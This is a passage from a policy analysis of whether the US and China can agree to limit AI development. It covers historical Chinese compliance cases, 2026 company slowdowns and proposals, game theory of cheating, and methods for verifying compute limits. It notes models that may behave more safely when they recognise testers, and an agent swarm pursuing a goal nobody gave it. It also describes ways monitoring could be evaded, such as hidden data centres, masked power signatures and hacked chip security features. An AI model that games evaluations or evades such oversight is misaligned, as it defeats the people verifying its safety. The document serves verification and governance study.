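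There is some evidence that Chinese controls eventually reduced the supply of fentanyl. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States fell to about 48,000 in 2024. In a paper in *Science* in January 2026, Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued that the fentanyl market had suffered a shortage, possibly because of Chinese action against precursors. Wider treatment and a shrinking number of users are other plausible causes of the fall in deaths. If Chinese action did cause a shortage, the trade became harder only when Beijing acted against precursors, at least four years after it banned the drug.

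### Missile and nuclear exports

During the 1980s Beijing cut military spending and encouraged its state-owned arms companies to earn money abroad. They sold Saudi Arabia several dozen missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, in a deal that outsiders valued at about $3 billion. The two governments kept the deal secret for more than a year before American intelligence discovered it in 1988.

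China then made a series of promises under American pressure. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and told Washington that it would observe international guidelines restricting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over transfers of M-11 missile technology to Pakistan, and lifted them when China gave further assurances. Many American analysts saw the second round of transfers as retaliation for the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992.

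Sometimes little money was at stake. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium enrichment machines, for roughly $70,000. When the sale became public in 1996, Washington held up government-backed loans for American business in China. Beijing said it had not known of the sale, which may have been true, since China had few officials to review exports and no detailed law on what companies could sell. In May, Beijing promised not to help nuclear facilities that were outside international inspection.

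Over the following years Beijing built such a system. It issued rules on nuclear exports in 1997, on nuclear-related goods with civilian uses in 1998 and on missile technology in 2002. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a history of Chinese non-proliferation policy, Evan Medeiros gives much of the credit to American pressure and incentives, and to Beijing's growing wish to be seen as a responsible power. Some of the incentives were commercial. Washington allowed Chinese rockets to launch American satellites, and in 1998 it brought into force an agreement that let American companies sell China nuclear reactors.

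Some companies also came to have American business that sanctions could hurt. In 2003 the United States banned imports from NORINCO, a state arms maker that sold large amounts of consumer goods to Americans, because of its dealings with Iran. NORINCO later adopted an internal system for screening its exports. Smaller traders with no American business were harder to influence. The United States charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman, with supplying Iran's missile programme and offered a $5 million reward in 2014, but China did not hand him over. By then, Chinese exporters had largely stopped selling complete long-range missiles, and the remaining disputes were mostly about parts and materials.

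### What changed Beijing's conduct

| Case | Gain from breaking the promise | Who exposed it | Main pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | About 1,000 yuan a tonne | Atmospheric scientists, then EIA | Publicity, treaty members | Emissions back to the old level by 2019 |
| Commercial hacking | Years of research saved | Security companies, US prosecutors | Criminal charges, threatened sanctions | Fewer intrusions, then a partial recovery |
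| Fentanyl | Small profits for many small sellers | US customs and police | Tariffs, diplomacy | Finished drug largely replaced by precursors |
| Missile and nuclear exports | From $70,000 to about $3 billion a sale | US intelligence | Sanctions, trade incentives | Export laws, fewer large sales |

Outsiders revealed the scale of the problem in all four cases, even where Chinese agencies had been enforcing the rules. Between 2010 and mid-2018, for example, Chinese authorities found 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes (Hou, 2019), but they apparently missed an illegal industry that was releasing thousands of tonnes a year. Foreign evidence made the problem harder for Beijing to deny and gave the environment ministry a reason to override local officials. But exposure works only if it reveals something the promise clearly forbids, which a measurement of CFC-11 did much better than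 evidence of a break-in at an aerospace company.

The substitutes available to companies explain much of the difference in results. Foam makers could keep their customers by paying slightly more for a legal chemical. Fentanyl suppliers also found a substitute, but it kept the drug trade going. A company that wants a competitor's secret design can legally only do the research itself or pay for a licence, so the temptation to steal returned when the political pressure changed. Negotiators therefore need to ask what companies will do instead when a rule takes effect, and whether that would be any safer.

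Linking promises to other interests has helped persuade Beijing to make agreements, but it has also made those agreements fragile. Sanctions and the offer of reactor sales gave Chinese leaders a reason to accept export controls. But the dispute over Taiwan stopped cooperation on fentanyl for more than a year and may have led to missile transfers to Pakistan. Of the four agreements, the ozone treaty was the least tied to other issues and recovered the fastest. An agreement from the AI talks could be fragile too, because the talks are tied to the trade negotiations.

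Promises also lasted longer when Beijing turned them into domestic law and had an agency apply it. The 2002 missile rules survived several periods of bad relations with Washington, while the hacking pledge depended on the leaders' continued interest. Four cases are too few to prove this, and Beijing may write laws for the promises it already intends to keep.

### Where AI differs

AI training is easier to hide than any activity in these precedents. A training run releases no distinctive gas that a station in South Korea could measure, so checks would have to work by other means, and faster. The ozone layer could tolerate the five years that scientists took to report the new CFC-11 emissions, but a secret training run could change who leads in AI in far less time.

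AI also matters far more to Beijing than any of the activities it agreed to stop. CFC-11 was an outdated chemical, and fentanyl only caused the state problems. Missile exports earned substantial money, but China kept and continued to improve its own missiles. A limit on training would require Beijing to give up a capability it wants for itself. The limit would have to apply to Washington too, whereas the earlier promises required little change from American companies. The cases therefore support the pessimist more on the fifth level of restraint than on the lower ones. A reporting duty or a ban on exporting certain weights is more like the export controls that Beijing accepted in the 1990s.

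The one difference that makes AI easier to police is that fewer companies are involved. Inspectors looking for CFC-11 had to search for workshops hidden behind other businesses, and fentanyl suppliers can quickly change their names. Only a few dozen Chinese developers train large models, fewer still work near the frontier, and the authorities know where to find them. When an activity depends on a few suppliers, Beijing can monitor them all, as it did by putting inspectors in all 16 carbon tetrachloride plants. It could do the same with large data centres, but their owners include Alibaba and Tencent, which have far more influence in Beijing than a foam factory in Zhejiang does.

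## What Washington and American companies would accept

The pessimist's fourth premise, that Washington will not restrain its own companies, is too broad, because Washington does restrain them when it wants to keep technology from foreigners. It stops Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and in 2026 it also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, as the American Action Forum, a think tank, noted in a review of export controls. But no federal law lets an agency stop an American company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, and Trump has not asked for one.

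### Trump's position

Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has also called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", The Indian Express reported in *The AI safety debate*. Yet on 29 September, four days after ruling out "putting on brakes", he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

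On the day of the Shenzhen summit, he spoke against "globalist regulation" and for "reasonable rules". The two statements are consistent if he accepts voluntary rules for American companies but rejects any international authority over them. His tone has softened since September, but he still has not backed compulsory limits. One reason is that China might close the gap, an argument he has made for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Bessent's remark that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" fits the same position, that the talks may cover accidents and weapons but not the AI race.

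### What Amodei and Altman propose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. He did not propose halting training.

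His plan had three steps. First, companies would give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warned that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals among rivals. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need Washington's help.

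On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits the models. Authorities can block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk to society is unacceptable.
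3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
5. Authorities can stop training or deployment if a model reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

If Congress passed such a law, the fourth premise would be false. The waiting period could slow development considerably. For a company that trained a much stronger model every six months, it would take up a third to a half of the time between models. Research would continue with human staff and older models, so the delay would be shorter than the waiting period.

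A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

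OpenAI's proposal goes further in principle than Amodei's plan, because it would cap AI's capabilities even if AI were perfectly aligned with human intentions. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They rely on standards shared between laboratories, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

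Altman and Brockman did not mention China, whereas Amodei wants the US to regulate AI at home, block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end Chinese remote access to data centres, and crack down on distillation. He wrote that this combination would give "the best of both worlds", according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He supports safety talks with Beijing and praised the incident channel, but he would not relax export controls in exchange for a deal. Under his proposals, the US would ask China to accept limits on its AI while cutting off more of its access to American technology.

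### How much time the American lead buys

Amodei's own figures suggest that the United States could not slow down for long enough alone. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. But in the second essay he put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even a 12-month lead would cover only the shortest delay he hopes for, and the rest would have to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down as well.

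Some analysts think the American lead is more durable than it looks. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would also wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

The American lead in compute may also allow some slowing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the lead at about nine to one. ChinaTalk argues that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so a large cut in compute reduces capability less than one might expect. A nine-to-one lead is slightly more than three doublings, and giving up half of American compute would remove one of them. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool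 its compute while the United States could not. If five American companies shared their country's compute equally, for example, each would have only 1.8 times as much as all of China.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to "signal seriousness to China", negotiate, and resume, slowly, only if Beijing insisted on racing. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If it takes a year, American law and export controls might provide enough time, but if it takes a decade, only an agreement with China can.

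Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy Washington. On a trip there, she asked people who favoured stricter controls how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. If the US formally offered to accept any limit that China accepted, it would no longer need a particular lead before slowing down, but nobody with the power to make that offer has done so. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei at least to state whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

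### What the companies have held back

American companies slowed some of their work in 2026. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training by trial and reward, and "pretraining" means the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced in August |
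| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, length not given |
| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |
| Meta | Its Muse agent | Length not given |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | 14 days each, as a trial |

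OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the August dates, and Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release. OpenAI acted after security incidents. Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's delay in pretraining, which the company chose to protect the model's weights and improve its behaviour. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

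Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Anthropic's 14-day trial wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to require. Not all of Anthropic's rivals slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. The reversal supports the pessimist, because a company that had made safety part of its brand decided that it could not stop alone, although the November delay shows that it can still wait six weeks.

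### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record sale that raised $81.3 billion. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models ten days before the listing.

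The delay is probably real, though. Anthropic had disclosed it as a risk to investors in its listing prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. The share price is weaker evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic's shares were trading about 8% higher on the day of the essay, but funds that track the MSCI indexes also had to buy them that day.

Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that keep smaller ones out. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let the incumbents "close the club behind them". Liu Dian of Fudan University made a similar argument in China. Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a firm like Argil would be exempt, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would not.

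Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He said in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders measure the loss. But both ask for rules that would also bind their competitors, as one would expect if being cautious alone puts them at a disadvantage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, thinks companies already have strong enough reasons to make their systems safe.

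### What Congress might pass

Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and public concern about AI have made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had urged both governments to use the September talks to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development. The current president does not support limits on the race and could veto a bill.

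The right was less enthusiastic. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote for the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Tighter limits on China are much closer to becoming law. Lawmakers are negotiating over three export bills, which they may attach to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to foreign competitors, the Chip Security Act would require ways to detect smuggling, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to buy chipmaking equipment from suppliers in other countries. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that many Republicans have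 joined Democrats in calling for tighter controls. Congress could therefore adopt the half of Amodei's plan that targets China and leave out the half that restrains American companies.

### The limits already in force

Export controls are the only limits in this dispute that already carry legal penalties. Chinese companies may buy chips up to Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but demand has been weak because Beijing has steered them towards Chinese chips. Some companies rented better hardware abroad, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented compute to restrict that too.

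Some operators that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Another source said the new restrictions could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. American officials may therefore impose a longer delay on Moonshot than any American company has accepted for itself. But the delay would come with no safety conditions, and a company short of chips may cut back on testing to save compute for training.

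The controls also cost American companies sales. In February the White House and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, sided with Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips to China. They argued that Chinese dependence on American technology would hold back China's own chip industry, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Lawfare reported that Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks no permissive policy can protect national security and that Washington should ban all AI chip exports to China.

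### Whether export controls help or hurt the talks

Supporters of the export controls argue that they slow Chinese development without Beijing's consent and give Washington something to trade. There is good evidence that the controls slow development. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes him alongside a Tencent executive who called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that China's best chips were falling further behind America's, in large part because of the controls. Smuggling weakens the controls, though nobody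 knows by how much.

The case for trading chip controls for safety limits is weaker. Beijing would presumably value relief from the controls, but neither government has publicly offered such an exchange. More H200 licences would be a poor offer while Beijing discourages companies from using the H200s already available. Chipmaking equipment or rented access to newer chips would probably be worth more to China, but Amodei and the supporters of the three bills want to restrict them.

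The two benefits also conflict. If the United States relies on controls to keep the lead that gives it room to be cautious, giving them up for an agreement would shrink that lead. Easing the controls would make sense only if the limits China accepted in return slowed its most dangerous work at least as much as the extra chips sped it up.

Opponents argue that the controls persuade Beijing that American talk of safety is a pretext for holding China back. Statements by American companies make this easy to believe. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile partly because he asked for tighter controls.

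Even so, the controls have not prevented talks. Beijing agreed to the SI Dialogue and the incident channel while the controls were in force, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened them. Suspicion matters more for a limit on training than for talks, because China would have to give up something valuable and trust the United States to do the same.

Opponents also say the controls speed up the development of China's chip industry. Kyle Chan told VOA that companies that have adapted to domestic hardware will have a head start. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but the Chinese industry may become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

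Export controls are probably not the only cause of this shift, because Beijing wants self-reliance in chips for its own reasons. Looser controls might therefore not reverse the shift. If Chinese training systems succeed, the controls will slow Chinese companies less and Washington will have less to offer in a negotiation. The decisions on overseas data centres due by February may therefore come while American leverage is still near its strongest. Washington could make a licence conditional on safety tests of the models that Chinese customers train in those data centres, but it has not publicly proposed this.

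## Why mutual restraint is hard to commit to and how it could be checked

Even if Washington and Beijing both preferred a shared limit to a race, each could do better by signing the limit and secretly breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because neither government can prove today that it will keep its promise later. The pessimist's fifth premise is that nobody could detect cheating in time. How quickly cheating must be detected depends on what the cheater gains, what both sides lose if the agreement collapses, and how much they care about the future.

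### How quickly cheating must come to light

Suppose two countries choose every quarter whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each receives a payoff R. If both race, each receives P, which is lower because they spend more and run greater risks. A country that races while its rival holds back receives T, the highest of the three (T > R > P), so in any single quarter it does better by cheating on a restrained rival than by holding back too.

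Restraint can still hold if the countries expect to deal with each other for years. Suppose that a country that catches the other cheating goes back to racing and never cooperates again. A cheat that stays hidden for k quarters gains T − R in each of them, then loses R − P in every later quarter. Let δ (delta) be the weight that governments give to the next quarter compared with the present one. Of the total weight on all present and future quarters, the share δ^k falls after discovery and the rest falls before it. Cheating doesn't pay if the weighted losses after discovery are at least as large as the weighted gains before it, which works out as

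δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numbers in the table are invented and only illustrate the condition. In every row, R = 3.

| Invented example | (T − R) / (T − P) | Quarters available for detection |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, P = 1, δ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Commercial gains raise T to 7 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Less patient governments, δ = 0.8 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Cheat keeps an advantage after discovery, worth 2 instead of 1 | 0.67 | 3 |

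In the first row, restraint is worth 30 over the whole future. Cheating is worth 28.7 if inspectors discover it after six quarters and 30.9 if they discover it after seven, so they have a year and a half to find it before it becomes worth more than restraint. If a secret model also brings in sales and investment, they have nine months.

The last row is the most worrying for AI. The two countries may not return to an even race after cheating is discovered, because the country that cheated keeps the model it trained and what its engineers learned. If that advantage is worth as much in later quarters as mutual restraint would have been, even detecting the cheating after one quarter would not deter it.

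### Why the time may get shorter

The time available for detection can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because it has less left to copy as it closes the gap. Because both countries keep adding compute during the pause, a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

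Faster catch-up requires closer inspection. After about 19 months in Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If both sides also did the same amount of safety research, and could verify it, cooperation would be worth more and the agreement could last about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make it stable for nearly all of a three-year pause. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, would have the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, so monitoring would have to be cheaper still. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact numbers of months mean little. But the need for more monitoring as a pause goes on is hard to avoid if chips keep accumulating.

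The closer the rivals are, the less time there is to police a pause. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's standard monitoring cost the two could not start an agreement. A pause is therefore easier to police when the American lead is large, which is also when Washington has the least reason to accept one. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* similarly argues that a leader expecting a lasting and decisive advantage would not want to give its rival even the warning that comes from a weaker agreement, in which each side only declares its large training runs.

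Deterrence does not require certain detection. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. The 32% comes from the same fraction, (T − R) / (T − P), with Gan's payoffs in place of the invented ones. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and few governments would rely for their security on a rival deciding that cheating isn't worthwhile. They would probably demand much more monitoring than deterrence requires.

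### When racing back is a mistake

A government that fears its own AI systems enough may prefer to hold back even when its rival races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a race game in which each player's unsafe work adds to the risk that its own project ends in disaster. Without that risk, two players who both race do better than two who both play safe, so they have nothing to negotiate. Once the risk can exceed about 13%, both would do better by playing safe, but unsafe work remains tempting in every round, so moderate fear of disaster leaves them with a commitment problem.

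Greater fear of catastrophe can remove the incentive to cheat. If a government thinks a secret training run would probably end in disaster, the payoff it expects from cheating (T) falls below the payoff from mutual restraint (R), even if it would never be caught. It may also decline to race when its rival cheats. Gan argues that a country that discovers a breach should resume development only if the strategic position it would regain, allowing for the chance that it doesn't survive the race, outweighs the extra cost and the extra danger to everything else it values. With Gan's main numbers, resuming stops making sense once the government puts the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race above about 53%. If it values survival four times as highly, the threshold falls to about 37%.

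Mutual restraint requires each government to believe that its own programme would add substantially to the danger and that building advanced AI first would not protect it. A general belief that AI is dangerous is not enough, because a government that expects its rival's system to cause a catastrophe anyway loses little by racing too. Each government must also have reason to think the other is equally afraid. Neither Trump, who calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax, nor Beijing, which puts growth first, has shown such beliefs.

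If only one country fears a race, an agreement can be harder to keep, because its rival can cheat safely if it knows that country is too frightened to respond. When Gan assumes an 80% risk of catastrophe from an immediate race, the leader's threat to resume is not believable for the first six months of the pause. After that, safety research has reduced the risk enough to make the threat believable, but the rising cost of monitoring ends the agreement about four months later.

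### Who has to agree at home

The game treats each country as a single player, but negotiators have to bargain with the other government while keeping the support of domestic groups that could block a deal. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game. He called the set of agreements that would win enough domestic support a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

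An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump could avoid that vote by making a political commitment instead, but his successor could drop it. Only Congress could pass a new law to bind companies.

In China, the standing committee of the national legislature formally ratifies important treaties, but it does not overrule the Communist Party's leaders. Putnam's idea still applies because he counted informal approval as ratification, along with the cooperation of any group needed to carry out an agreement. A limit on training would need the cooperation of several ministries, city governments and the companies themselves. Asia Society also lists the armed forces among the bodies with a stake in frontier AI.

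If Xi agreed to foreign inspections of large data centres, the state security ministry would worry about spies, the industry ministry about lost output, the host city about its investment and Alibaba about its customers' data. None could easily reject the agreement, but they could ask for exemptions, define "large" narrowly or take months to issue the inspectors' permits. A duty to report incidents would affect fewer of these interests, so it should be easier to carry out.

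Putnam distinguished a government that chooses to break its word from one that cannot make its own side comply. The other government may be unable to tell which has happened. An undeclared training run in Hangzhou could be a secret Chinese government project or the work of a company that hoped to avoid a fine, and Chinese officials would face the same uncertainty about a run in California. If either government treated every breach as the other's policy, one reckless company could end an agreement that both leaders wanted.

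In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a partial answer, which is to require governments to report breaches on their own territory. A government that promptly reports a breach is probably not behind it, while one that stays silent looks complicit. They also propose responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of one computing cluster. This would be much safer than the permanent punishment in the repeated game, although a patient government that was cheating could use each step to gain time.

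### What each level requires

The five levels of restraint differ greatly in how much one government must learn about the other's companies.

| Level | What the other government must establish | How it could do so |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of views | That the meeting took place | No special checks |
| 2. Incident notification | That no serious incident went unreported | Victims' reports, network evidence, whistle-blowers |
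| 3. Shared testing standards | That the results are genuine and belong to the model in use | Repeating tests on secure computers |
| 4. Conditions on release | That every released model met the condition | Comparing public models with the tested versions |
| 5. Limits on training | That nobody trained a forbidden model anywhere | Accounting for nearly all large-scale compute |

Checks on release are relatively simple for open-weight models, because inspectors can download and test the models themselves. They are less reliable for models that companies keep on their own servers. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them safer answers. Checking public products also reveals nothing about systems that a company uses only internally.

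Baker and colleagues divide verifying a limit on training into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that companies used their chips as declared and that the declared work was allowed. They must also rule out undeclared work in known data centres and find any undeclared data centres. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so even excellent checks on known data centres are of little use if a large one can stay hidden.

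Researchers have proposed many ways to check mutual restraint. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an early list in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) included inspections, a register of chip locations, satellites, power monitoring and whistle-blowers. Later work has added detailed designs for monitoring the chips themselves. The main methods are at very different stages of development.

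| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and stock checks | Who holds new chips, and where | Usable now, given access |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | In use |
| Security features on chips | Which code and data a chip ran | Partly built, not secure enough |
| Network taps and sensors | Whether activity fits a declaration | Laboratory work |
| Inspectors | Chips, equipment and records on site | Usable now, given access |
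| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | Secret projects of any kind | In use or possible within a year |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are easier to track than old ones are to find. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from these suppliers to a registered data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check that the chip is still there. Trusted servers measure how long the chip takes to respond. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The method is new but much less intrusive than an inspection.

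Companies had already acquired an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to named companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten hidden data centres of 100,000 chips each.

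Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for such a small building. One image-recognition program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

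Electricity use can also help reveal a secret data center, but not reliably. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much. A determined state could therefore run a large secret site off the public grid, but it would still have to buy the equipment, build the site and keep its workers quiet.

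### Seeing what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The most precise method uses security features inside the chip. One feature, secure boot, allows a chip to start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of every job. Another, confidential computing, lets an inspector test a company's model without seeing the model and without the company seeing the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic.

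Baker and colleagues think current chips are too easy to hack to be used to verify compliance. Researchers have repeatedly broken chip security features, and one graduate student defeated a certified Intel security module with a laptop. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments could examine the design and attach the devices to existing chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors record physical signs such as power use. Inspectors then rerun random parts of the declared work on a trusted computer cluster, where one side controls the machines and the other controls what information leaves the room. If the results match the copied data and the declared work accounts for the power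 used, a large secret run is unlikely. Small amounts of undeclared work could still go undetected within the margin of error.

Researchers are still testing the basic ideas. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses 62 recordings, totalling 23.4 hours, of the current that chips draw. Some include attempts at evasion, such as mixing training with ordinary use of the model. The test model has 168 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than 16,000 times as many. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power use of a whole site. Training repeats the same steps, which produces a regular beat in power use that the paper's model of ordinary use lacks. But if the site's electrical equipment suppresses frequencies close to that beat, the beat disappears and the rest of the pattern looks normal.

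Undeclared work may be easier to hide in American data centres than in Chinese ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A secret run of a given size would use a much smaller share of the American companies' chips than of Alibaba's, so customers would be less likely to notice a shortage. Beijing therefore has a reason of its own to insist on precise checks.

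### Inspectors, whistle-blowers and spies

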